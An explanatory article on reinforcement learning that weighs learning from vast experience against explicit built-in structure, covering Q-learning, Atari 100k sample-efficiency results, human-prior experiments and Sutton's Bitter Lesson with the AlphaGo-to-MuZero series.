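# Vast experience or explicit structure in reinforcement learning agents: sample efficiency and interpretability

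## How agents learn from reward, and what explicit structure means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by acting and observing the results. After each action it receives a number, the reward, instead of being shown the right move, and its goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent stores what it learns in a neural network with many layers. These agents have matched or beaten people at Go, chess and many Atari video games, but they usually need a lot of practice, and people can't easily tell what an agent has learned by looking at the numbers inside its network. Some researchers instead build agents that hold knowledge in parts with a stated meaning, such as objects, rules or lines of code. They argue that these agents learn from less practice and that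 people can inspect them.

### A game with five cells

In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, Murphy (2024) uses a game small enough to work through by hand. The game has five cells in a column. The agent starts in one of the three middle cells (1, 2 and 3 from the top) and can move up or down. Entering the bottom cell earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. An episode, meaning one play of the game, ends when the agent enters the top or bottom cell.

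The state is the cell in which the agent stands, and the actions are up and down. An environment step is one action plus the observation and reward that follow, and researchers measure an agent's experience in these steps. In Atari, one step usually covers four video frames because the agent repeats each action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The best policy here is to go down in every state. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and the agent can see the whole state, the problem is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting of the field.

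Rewards that come later usually count for less. The agent multiplies a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^k, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17, so the shorter route is worth slightly more. In the column game with γ = 0, only the move from cell 3 into the goal has any value, so an agent in cell 1 has no basis for choosing a move. With γ = 1, both moves from cell 2 are worth the same, since the agent can move up and still come down to the goal later.

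The value of a state is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same quantity for taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the best policy and γ = 0.9, the action values are these:

| Cell | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 |

An agent that had this table would only need to pick the larger number in each row.

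### The Q-learning update

Q-learning is a method for filling in the table by playing. The agent starts with zeros. Whenever it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The first two terms in the bracket form the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action according to the current table. The whole bracket is the error, the target minus the old entry. The learning rate η sets how much of this error the agent corrects in each update.

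Suppose the agent has stepped from cell 3 into the goal once, so that Q(3, down) = 1 and all other entries are still 0. It now moves down from cell 2 to cell 3 and receives no reward. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the error is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. With η = 0.5, Q(2, down) rises to 0.45, and to 0.675 after the next such move. With η = 1, which is safe in a game without chance, it rises to 0.9 in one move.

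Murphy traces a run with η = 1. The first episode takes five steps and changes only the entry for the winning move. Cell 2 gets its value in the second episode and cell 1 in the third, so by the ninth step "down" has the higher number in every row. The reward's influence spreads backwards through the table, here by one cell per episode.

The agent also has to try actions that look bad, or it will never find out whether any of them are good. A common method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks in the right way, Q-learning provably converges to the correct table.

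### When a network replaces the table

A table needs a row for every state, but an Atari screen can show too many different pictures for any table to hold. Deep Q-learning therefore replaces the table with a neural network, which takes the picture as input and returns a value for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the squared difference between the network's value and the same target as before. The best-known agent of this kind is the deep Q-network (DQN) of 2015.

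The update rule is nearly the same for a network as for a table, but its effects differ. Updating one table entry leaves the others unchanged, whereas updating a network changes weights that all states share. Sharing weights lets the network give sensible values for screens it has never seen, but it also means an update can make correct values wrong. The target moves too, because it is computed from the weights that the update has just changed. Murphy describes this as the network "chasing its own tail". To limit this, DQN computes its targets from an older copy of the weights. It also stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so that it can use each step several times.

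These measures help, but learning is no longer guaranteed to converge. A classic counterexample has seven states and no rewards, so the correct value of every state is zero, and setting all eight weights to zero would represent this exactly. Yet a closely related update rule makes the weights grow without bound when it is trained on data from a policy other than the one being evaluated.

With a network, there is also no longer a row to look up. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, describe what a network has learned as distributed across its units, whereas most symbolic data structures keep each piece of information in a definite place.

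### Agents with and without a model

Q-learning is model-free, meaning the agent learns which actions are good without learning to predict what the environment will do. Some model-free agents learn a policy directly, without learning values, and others learn both. A model-based agent plans with a world model, which predicts the next state and reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides model-based methods into those that learn the model from data and those that use a known one.

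For the column game, a world model consists of six predictions, such as "down from cell 2 leads to cell 3, reward 0". An agent that had all six could calculate the values without making a move. The first pass over the cells gives cell 3 a value of 1, the second gives cell 2 a value of 0.9, and the third gives cell 1 a value of 0.81. If someone then moved the prize to the top, the agent would correct its reward predictions and recalculate, while a Q-learner would have to keep playing until new updates had replaced its old values.

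Planning by searching through possible futures before every move is slow. Some agents avoid this by training an ordinary policy on imagined play. In either case, the agent may imagine states for which it has little data, where its model's predictions are unreliable.

### From opaque to explicit

An agent with a world model is not necessarily readable, since the model can also be a neural network. The least readable kind of agent is a neural network policy, which turns a picture into an action through steps that have no stated meaning. A neural world model that predicts the next picture gives people a prediction to inspect, but the computation behind it stays in the weights. An object-centric model represents a scene as separate objects with properties such as position, shape and type, so the column game becomes "agent in row 3, goal in row 5". Rules and decision trees also state what follows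 from such facts, for example "if the goal is below, move down". A program can do all this and also use variables, loops and functions.

Geffner (2021), in *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan*, gives an example of a rule from a delivery game in which an agent collects objects on a grid. The action "pick" has three preconditions: the object is in a certain cell, the agent is in the same cell, and the agent's hand is empty. It has three effects: the agent holds the object, the object is no longer in the cell, and the hand is no longer empty. The rule holds for any number of objects and any grid size. "Explicit structure" here means structure like this, whose parts each have a meaning of their own and can be reused elsewhere.

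The order is rough, because a long program may be harder to follow than a small tree, and many agents are mixtures, for instance when a network finds the objects and then rules act on them. It also matters which component is explicit, because a person can learn what the agent expects to happen from a readable world model and what it will do from a readable policy.

### Three accounts of knowledge

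Sample efficiency is how few environment steps an agent needs to reach a given level of performance on a task. It is the usual measure in arguments about fast learning, and it leaves a good deal out. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that developers can "buy" any level of skill at a known task, either with unlimited training data or with unlimited prior knowledge, and that a fair comparison has to control for both. For reinforcement learning it helps to divide the data again, which gives three accounts on which an agent's knowledge can be charged:

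- steps on the task itself;
- prior experience, meaning data on which the agent trained before it met the task;
- the designer's work, meaning the assumptions and settings that people put in.

Prior knowledge, or inductive bias, consists of assumptions that favour some hypotheses before any data from the task arrive. In the column game, the Q-learner needed nine steps. An agent whose programmer wrote "always go down" needs none, and an agent that had practised on a thousand similar columns might also need none. If so, both are equally efficient in steps and beat the Q-learner, but this count omits the programmer's work and the earlier practice.

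The designer's work is the easiest of the three to overlook, even in agents known for learning from raw pixels. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the effort involved is often hidden, because researchers inherit settings from earlier work without knowing how much tuning went into them. Common Atari agents clip rewards to between −1 and 1, repeat each action a fixed number of times, and shrink the screen to 84 × 84 grey pixels. Many also treat the loss of a life as the end of the game.

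Hessel and colleagues replaced such hand-made devices with components that adapt during learning. On Atari, performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose. They then tested both versions, without further tuning, on 28 continuous control tasks, and the adaptive agent did better on many of them. The hand-made devices had sped up learning on Atari but made the agent somewhat less general.

### What it takes to read an agent

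An agent is interpretable by design if people can directly read the parts that produce its behaviour. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) notes that a small Q-table is interpretable in this sense because a user can look up why the agent prefers an action. Post-hoc interpretation instead tries to find out what a trained, opaque network represents and computes.

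A common technique between the two is to train an opaque policy and then fit a readable one, called a surrogate, to imitate it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that build a surrogate; half of these surrogates are decision trees. A surrogate explains the original agent only to the extent that it imitates that agent accurately. If the surrogate acts in place of the original agent, the accuracy of the imitation no longer matters, only how well the surrogate performs.

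Saulières also separates explanations by their target, which may be one action, one stretch of play or the whole policy. Explaining one action does not explain the policy. A person can trace any single decision through a decision tree with ten thousand branches and still have no idea how the agent will behave in general. Even the three-row table above shows only that the agent goes down from cell 2 because 0.90 exceeds 0.73, not that a prize below is the reason for those numbers. A world model would contain that fact, but a Q-learner doesn't have one.

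### Learned or built in, opaque or explicit

Discussions of structure often confuse where an agent's knowledge came from with what form it takes. Knowledge learned from experience and knowledge built in by a designer can each be explicit or implicit. Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023), in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, survey ways of giving an agent extra information about how a problem divides into parts. They list sample efficiency and interpretability as separate benefits, and a method may deliver one without the other.

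| | Opaque | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned** | DQN's weights | Action rules recovered from data |
| **Built in** | Symmetries fixed in a network's weights | Deep Blue; a hand-written "pick" rule |

Familiar examples of the two approaches are DQN, which learns from vast experience, and Deep Blue, the IBM chess program with explicit structure that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chollet places Deep Blue at the extreme of systems that consist of hard-coded knowledge.

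An agent can have built-in knowledge and still be opaque. In a column game where the prize may lie at either end and the screen shows where, turning the picture upside down reverses the correct action. Van der Pol and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, build symmetries of this kind into networks by forcing them to use the same weights for matching situations, which made them learn faster. The designer can state the symmetry in a sentence, but the trained policy is still a neural network and no easier to read than any other.

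Geffner argues for the remaining combination, structure that is both learned and explicit. People have usually written action rules by hand, but an algorithm can also search for them. In one formulation, the learner receives only graphs, with points for states and arrows for possible moves, and looks for the simplest set of rules that would generate graphs of the same shape. This method has recovered rules for the Tower of Hanoi and for stacking blocks. The designer still supplies the language for the rules, so "learned" is a matter of degree here too.

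How fast someone learns a new task may depend less on where their prior knowledge came from than on whether they have it before they start. Lake and colleagues argue that people pick up new games quickly partly because they already know that the world contains solid, lasting objects, and that this helps whether infants are born with the idea or acquire it. The origin does affect whether the experience needed to gain that knowledge counts as part of the person's own learning.

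EMPA and AXIOM, two agents that learn simple video games quickly, both start with assumptions about objects and store what they learn in explicit form. When such an agent needs fewer steps than a deep network, the result alone does not show whether the built-in assumptions or the explicit form made the difference.

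## Why deep reinforcement learning needs so much experience

A standard training run on one Atari game lasts 200 million video frames. That is 50 million environment steps, or about 38 days of non-stop play at the console's 60 frames per second. Researchers still train for this long. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), for example, reports five such runs for every game. AlphaGo and the Dota 2 agent OpenAI Five used far more experience, which *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) puts at tens of thousands of years of human play for each.

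The usual test of sample efficiency is Atari 100k, which allows an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, or 400,000 frames and 111 minutes of play per game. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) notes that agents without such a limit usually get 500 times as much experience.

Researchers convert each game score to a human-normalised score, on which random play is 0% and a reference human is 100%:

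(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the fixed reference scores, which come from the original DQN work. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 and the human scores 14.6, so an agent that averages 20 gets (20 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7), or 115%. The human was a professional tester with about two hours of practice, so 100% means competent play, well short of a record.

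### Exploring by accident

Suppose, for example, that a lock has 20 positions and two possible actions at each. The right action moves the agent to the next position, and the wrong one ends the episode and sends it back to the start. The only reward is 1 for opening the lock.

A Q-learner that has never opened the lock has a table full of zeros, so it chooses at random. It gets all 20 choices right with probability 1/2^20, so it needs 1,048,576 episodes on average to open the lock once. Most of these episodes end after a step or two, and the total is about 2.1 million steps.

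Suppose the agent instead records what each action did and prefers actions it hasn't tried. Of the 40 combinations of position and action, only 20 are wrong, and the agent makes each mistake at most once. It therefore opens the lock within 21 episodes, which take at most 230 steps in total.

Neither agent starts with any information about the code. The second must recognise a position when it returns to it, and it relies on actions having the same effect every time. Both conditions are harder to meet in a video game, where the same screen may never come back and "untried" needs a looser definition. One approach is to give the agent an extra reward, often called curiosity, for reaching situations that it predicts badly. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) used a small platform game with a single reward at the end. A standard model-free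 agent, A3C, did not come close to finishing it in 10 million steps. An agent with a curiosity reward finished a similar game after about 4 million steps.

### Credit that arrives late

When a basic Q-learner first opens the lock, it updates only the entry for the last action, so it hasn't yet learned the rest of the code. To pass value back to position 19, the agent has to reach that position again and choose correctly, which takes another 2^19 episodes of mostly random play. Position 18 then takes 2^18 more, and so on down to the first position. In total, this takes about another million episodes, so learning from the reward takes as long as finding it did.

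The agent can avoid this second million by storing the winning episode and updating its 20 steps in reverse order, which gives all 20 entries their values in one pass. It can also use n-step returns, which add up the rewards over n steps before using an estimate from the table or network. With n = 10, one update carries a reward back ten steps. But a longer stretch of play involves more luck and includes more actions that the current policy would no longer take.

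Discounting weakens distant rewards further. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 500 steps away is worth less than 0.01 now. At γ = 0.997, it is worth 0.22, but the agent then has to estimate sums of rewards over a much longer future.

### Targets that move

A network's targets depend on its own estimates, and errors in those estimates don't cancel out. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, the larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so the maximum in the Q-learning target is 0.5 too high on average. With the 18 actions of a full Atari controller, it would be close to 1 too high.

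*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another feedback loop. If firing earns a point, the update raises the value of firing on that screen, and the network also raises it on the next screen because the two look similar. Firing then looks like the best next action, which raises the target again. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, repeated updates can push the value towards 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, although the agent scored only once.

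As evidence, Chen and colleagues counted how often the agent's top-rated next action in the game Alien was the same as the one it had just taken, and the count stayed high throughout training. This fits their account, but Alien is a maze game, where continuing in the same direction is often correct.

Such errors increase the amount of experience the agent needs because it acts on its estimates. When two actions are close in value, a small error can make the agent choose the worse one, and it then collects data from worse play. The remedies also slow learning. For example, computing targets with an older copy of the network keeps them steadier but delays the effect of new information on them.

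### Experience thrown away

DQN's network has three convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, followed by two fully connected layers. Although DQN can reuse past steps from its replay buffer, it makes only one update for every four new steps, a replay ratio of 0.25. As a result, it learns much less from its data than it could.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation, 2017) learns a policy directly and keeps its data for even less time. It plays a batch of steps, estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected, and raises or lowers that action's probability accordingly. It makes several passes over the batch, limiting how much it can gain from changing any probability. Then it discards the batch, because the estimates apply only to the policy that collected the data. This design is reasonable when a simulator can produce new steps with little time or compute.

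Deep reinforcement learning agents can perform poorly when data is limited. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) compares agents after 10 million Atari frames, a twentieth of the standard amount. PPO had a median human-normalised score of 1% and a mean of −9%, which is worse than random play. The median was 12% for DQN, 40% for Rainbow, which adds six improvements to DQN, and 125% for DreamerV3, which learns a world model.

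### A thin signal

If an agent learns only whether it won or lost, the most information it can get from an episode is one bit. The exact amount depends on the probability p of winning:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Learning whether an episode succeeded gives an average of 1 bit of information when the probability of success, p, is one half, and 0.08 bits when p is 1%. For random play on the lock, it gives about 0.00002 bits, while the code contains 20 bits. If an agent were told only "opened" or "not opened", each failure would rule out just one of the 1,048,576 possible codes. Even if it never tried the same code twice, it would need about 524,000 episodes on average. The systematic agent needs only 11, because it also sees where each attempt failed.

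Atari games give points more than once per episode, but rewards are usually clipped to −1, 0 or 1, so they provide at most 1.6 bits of information per step. The screen provides far more data, since one 84 × 84 pixel image with 256 shades of grey takes 56,448 bits to store. Most of this is repetition or irrelevant to the score, but an agent that also learns to predict what it will see can learn from every step, including the many with no reward.

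### Learning without assumptions

How much data an agent needs also depends on what it assumes. A machine with ten switches, each on or off, has 2^10 = 1,024 states. If an agent has four actions, there are 4,096 pairs of state and action. A full transition table gives the probability of each of the 1,024 possible next states for every pair. Since the probabilities for each pair sum to 1, the last follows from the others, which leaves 4,096 × 1,023 = 4,190,208 numbers to learn.

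Now suppose that each switch's next position depends only on the action and on three of the current switches, called its parents, and that once these are known, the switches change independently of one another. Three parents have eight possible settings. For each setting and action, the model needs one number, the probability that the switch will be on:

10 switches × 8 settings × 4 actions = 320 numbers

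This is a factored model. It also learns more from each step, because one step updates ten of its 320 numbers but only one of the table's 4,096 rows. An agent needs at least 409,600 steps to see every row of the table 100 times, but it could see every case in the factored model 100 times in as few as 3,200 steps.

The model needs less data only if its assumptions are true. If one switch depends on four others instead of three, the model will be wrong about that switch however much data the agent collects. Someone also has to know which switches are the parents, or the agent has to learn them. Each switch has 120 possible sets of three parents, so learning them is feasible but takes extra data.

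For agents without such assumptions, there is a proven minimum. Azar, Munos and Kappen showed in 2013 that, for the hardest problems of a given size, the number of samples must be at least

c × SA / [(1 − γ)³ ε²] × log(SA / δ)

Here a sample is one trial of any state and action the learner likes, with rewards between 0 and 1. The terms are these:

- S is the number of states and A the number of actions. They appear as a product because a trial of one pair gives no information about any other.
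- ε is the largest error allowed in the action values. Halving it takes four times as many samples, as with any average of noisy measurements.
- δ is the accepted probability of missing that accuracy. It sits inside a logarithm, so greater certainty is cheap.
- 1 / (1 − γ) is the horizon, roughly how many future steps matter. Both the values and the errors in them build up over it. Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 makes the horizon 10 times longer and the cubed term 1,000 times larger.
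- c is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem.

The bound applies to a learner that can start every trial in any state it chooses. A real agent lacks this advantage and has to reach each state by playing, as in the lock. However, the bound describes worst cases that involve chance, and many games are much easier.

An eleventh switch would double S, and Atari games have far too many possible screens to count this way. DQN still learns to play them because its network treats similar screens alike. Treating them alike is also an assumption, although nobody wrote it down as a rule. An agent in a large world therefore needs some assumptions, but the bound does not show whether they must be explicit.

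### What people already know

Dubey and colleagues measured how much people rely on such assumptions. They built a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then redrew the graphics to hide one kind of knowledge at a time, leaving the rules, reward and shortest route unchanged. For each version they recruited 120 people online, each of whom played only once, without being told the goal.

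| Version | Minutes | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| As above, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
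| All of this visual knowledge hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. In the version with plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Knowing what a key is for helped players, but being able to pick out objects at all helped them more. When everything was hidden, many people gave up, even after Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average may therefore overstate how well people played.

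To test whether the altered games were just harder to see, Dubey and colleagues ran the curiosity-driven agent on a smaller game with similar changes. Plain blocks, decoys and disguised empty space made no significant difference to the agent. It needed nearly twice as many steps when no two platforms looked alike. They attributed this to its convolutional network, because such networks process similar-looking patches in similar ways. The averages cover only successful runs, but they support the view that people did worse in the altered games because they could no longer use what they knew.

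This knowledge explains only part of the gap between people and agents. In a pilot game, people needed about 3,000 key inputs and the agent about 4 million, over 1,300 times as many. Hiding all the visual knowledge in the main game made people only about 11 times slower. The two games differ, so the comparison is rough, but people clearly kept other advantages, such as knowing that things fall, that arrow keys move the character and that a game has a goal. A later study compared the EMPA agent directly with human players.

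Prior knowledge can also mislead. Dubey and colleagues made another game with a visible princess and rewards hidden elsewhere. All 30 human players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Getting more out of each step

Since 2015, neural agents have come to need far less experience, without being given objects or rules. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), a model-free agent built by Schwarzer and colleagues, is a distant descendant of DQN. It makes eight updates per environment step, 32 times DQN's rate, and its 15-layer network is four times the usual width.

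So many updates on so little data would normally make a network overfit to its earliest experience. BBF therefore resets its later layers to random weights every 40,000 updates and moves its convolutional layers halfway towards random weights. It keeps the replay buffer, so the agent can relearn from everything it has seen. After each reset, it starts with 10-step returns and a discount factor of 0.97, then shifts over 10,000 updates to 3-step returns and 0.997. The initial settings speed up learning about rewards, and the later ones make the value estimates more accurate.

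BBF also learns by self-prediction, predicting its own internal representation of future screens. Its scores fell substantially when Schwarzer and colleagues removed this part. An agent can instead predict the screens themselves. *NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which self-prediction worked better when observations contained distractions, while predicting observations worked better when rewards were rare.

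A bigger network isn't enough without these measures. The agent BBF builds on collapsed when its network grew. BBF also has a limit. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) made it about five times larger at two updates per step, and its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all runs, dropped from 84% to 72%. Averaging the estimates of five separate BBF networks raised it to 96% but took eight times the computation.

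Schwarzer and colleagues developed BBF on the 26 games of Atari 100k, so its settings might have suited only those games. They therefore tested it on 29 other games, which were harder. On both sets, BBF roughly matched DQN trained on 500 times as much data.

### Practising inside a model

Another way to reduce the real experience an agent needs is to give it a world model. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that the agent uses its real steps to learn a model of how the game works, then does most of its trial and error inside that model.

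*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, an agent with three networks that learn at the same time. The world model compresses each screen into a short code and predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The actor and the world model generate imagined sequences of 16 steps, starting from situations in the replay buffer, and the critic estimates the reward beyond the last step. In the real game, the actor chooses actions without searching ahead. DreamerV3 handled over 150 tasks with the same settings, and it was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a staged series of easier tasks.

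*EfficientZero V2* (2024) describes an agent that searches ahead by trying out sequences of actions in its learned model. The agent trains its policy to imitate the results of the search. It also uses the search to recalculate the values of old experience, which would otherwise reflect the weaker policy that collected it.

An agent can learn only what its world model captures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *DyMoDreamer* that the ball in Pong may be a single pixel, which the model can easily lose when it compresses the image. Their agent also receives an image showing only the regions that have just changed, whereas some other world models keep a separate slot for each object. In *From Observations to Events*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) train the model to predict where changes will occur. The methods in both papers build in the idea that moving things matter, but what the agents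 learn is still stored in network weights.

### How far two hours of play now goes

These are results on Atari 100k, with DQN's full-length training for comparison:

| Agent | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, with 500 times the data | 2015 | 220% | 95.9% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 190.4% | 116.0% |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 112.0% | 49.0% |
| BBF | 2023 | 224.7% | 91.7% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 242.8% | 128.6% |
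| Simulus | 2025 | 160.9% | 73.7% |
| EASimulus | 2026 | 181.8% | 77.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' agent | 2026 | 179.9% | 104.5% |

The figures for DQN and the first EfficientZero come from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021). The figures for Simulus, a world-model agent, come from a rerun by Peng and colleagues, who built EASimulus by adding event prediction to Simulus. Among the 2025 and 2026 agents that don't search ahead, Chen and colleagues' agent has the best median, and EASimulus has the best mean by a small margin.

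Neither overtakes EfficientZero V2, which *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named as the record holder. Peng and colleagues claim a new record only among agents that don't search. EfficientZero V2's reported mean and median need some care, because its published game-by-game scores give a mean of about 268% and a median of about 123%, but it leads the table on either pair of figures.

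The mean is so far above the median because a score can't fall much below 0% but has no upper limit. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human 30.5, so scoring 28.8 points above random play counts as 100%. EASimulus scores 236.5, or 815%. It also gets 728% in Boxing and 699% in Krull. Without these three games, its mean would drop from 182% to 108%. The median doesn't depend on how large the highest scores are. With 26 games, it is the average of the middle two scores, which for EASimulus are 85% in Kung-Fu Master and 69% in Bank Heist.

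Neither average shows how badly an agent does in its worst games. EASimulus scored 100 in Private Eye, 0.1% of the human score of 69,571, and reached 3% of the human score in Seaquest. Chen and colleagues' agent beat the human reference in only 14 of the 26 games, though that was more than any other agent in their comparison.

The benchmark also leaves out much of the exploration problem. Feigenbaum and colleagues say its 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory. When Chen and colleagues tried their agent on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, it gained most where rewards came often. It gained less in Maze and Heist, where rewards are rare and the agent has to find its way to them.

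## The case for learning from experience with little built in

Some leading researchers think it is a mistake in the long run to address deep reinforcement learning's need for experience by giving agents more knowledge at the start. The best known are Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led development of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

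Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay, based the argument on 70 years of AI research. It has four steps:

- Computation keeps getting cheaper.
- General methods that can use more computation, above all search and learning, have overtaken methods that rely on human knowledge.
- Built-in knowledge helps at first, but later it limits progress.
- Designers should therefore build in ways of learning and leave out what people have already learned.

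Sutton argues against building in things such as simple ideas about space, objects, other agents and symmetries, which are the kinds of knowledge that designers of structured agents want to include.

### Cheaper computation and cheaper experience

Far more computation becomes available within a few years, but Sutton says most researchers work as if the amount were fixed, in which case human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve an agent. Suppose the cost of computation halves every two years. A fixed budget then buys 32 times as much after ten years, and a hand-built agent that needs a tenth of the computation of a general one loses its advantage in under seven years.

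This assumes that the hand-built agent gains nothing from the extra computation, although its owners can buy more too. Cheaper computation favours general methods only if they make better use of it, so the argument depends heavily on its third step.

Cheaper computation lowers the cost of experience only when the environment runs on a computer. A simulated game of Go costs less every year, but a robot still needs about as long to pick up a cup. More computation can partly make up for slow experience, as BBF showed by learning more from each step than DQN. This fits Sutton's view, although BBF's success also depended on settings its designers had to work out.

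### Chess, speech and vision

Sutton's first historical case is Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov with massive search while most computer-chess researchers were trying to capture human understanding of the game. Chollet describes Deep Blue as hard-coded knowledge, which is partly right because people wrote much of the chess knowledge that guided its general search. Sutton accepts that learning played little part in Deep Blue, so the case supports search more than learning.

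In a 1970s speech recognition competition, programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, deep networks replaced early programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes.

Sutton chose these cases because they are prominent, so they don't show how often hand-built knowledge fails overall. The winning methods also had some knowledge built in, and the line between a way of learning and a piece of knowledge is not sharp. Vision networks, for example, use convolution, which applies the same pattern detector everywhere in an image and so assumes that a thing looks the same wherever it appears. Sutton counts convolution among the few notions that modern networks still need, even though it builds in a symmetry.

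### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The Go programs from Silver's team at DeepMind are a better test, because the team removed human knowledge in stages.

AlphaGo first learned from millions of positions in tens of thousands of human games (Quanta Magazine, 2018), then improved by playing against itself. During a match it used tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position. Neural networks suggested which moves to explore and estimated who was winning.

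AlphaGo Zero studied no human games and began with random moves. It learned in a cycle:

1. The network looks at the board and gives each move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win.
2. Tree search uses these numbers to look ahead, which produces better move probabilities than the network's own.
3. The program chooses a move from the improved probabilities and continues to the end of the game.
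4. Training adjusts the network to match the search's probabilities and the actual winner.

A better network makes the next search better, so the program can keep improving without a teacher. AlphaZero then applied one algorithm to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

MuZero searches without the rules, using three learned functions instead. The first turns the current position into an internal code, the second predicts the next code and reward after a given move, and the third uses a code to estimate good moves and the likely result. The search runs entirely on these codes and never constructs a future board. In Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, Silver said MuZero became superhuman at the board games as quickly as its predecessor. It also did well on Atari, where the team had previously been limited to model-free methods.

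| Program | What DeepMind removed | Result | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | – | Beat Lee Sedol | Tens of thousands of human games, plus self-play |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Human games and hand-made descriptions of positions | Beat that AlphaGo 100–0 | 4.9 million games in three days |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Features specific to Go | Superhuman at three games | 44 million games for chess, 24 million for shogi |
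| MuZero, 2019 | The rules, during search | Similar strength, and strong Atari play | 20 billion frames per Atari game in the largest runs |

Someone who played ten games of Go a day for 50 years would play about 180,000 games, so AlphaGo Zero played about 27 lifetimes' worth in three days. MuZero's 20 billion frames are 100 times the standard Atari run, or more than ten years of non-stop play per game. The series shows that agents can become stronger and more general with less human knowledge, but it doesn't show that they can do so with little experience. EfficientZero, a later agent that added further ways of learning to MuZero's design, is far more sample-efficient.

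### Does built-in knowledge set a ceiling?

AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a simpler search than AlphaGo, so its 100–0 win doesn't show that human games had held AlphaGo back. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and used hand-made descriptions of the board. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. This suggests that the human material limited AlphaGo Master, though the comparison involves only one trained program of each kind.

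Silver also argues that more learning removes errors that designers would be tempted to patch by hand. AlphaGo had "delusions", or persistent misjudgements of certain positions. The team collected 100 such positions, and Silver told Communications of the ACM that AlphaZero came to judge every one correctly without special training. But self-play corrects only the errors it exposes. In 2023 an amateur won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a superhuman program trained much like AlphaZero, by slowly encircling its stones. Another program had found this weakness by playing against KataGo and searching for ways to beat it.

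Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that systems that learn from human judgement face a similar limit. If an expert rates an agent's plan before anyone has tried it, the agent can't discover a good plan that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts.

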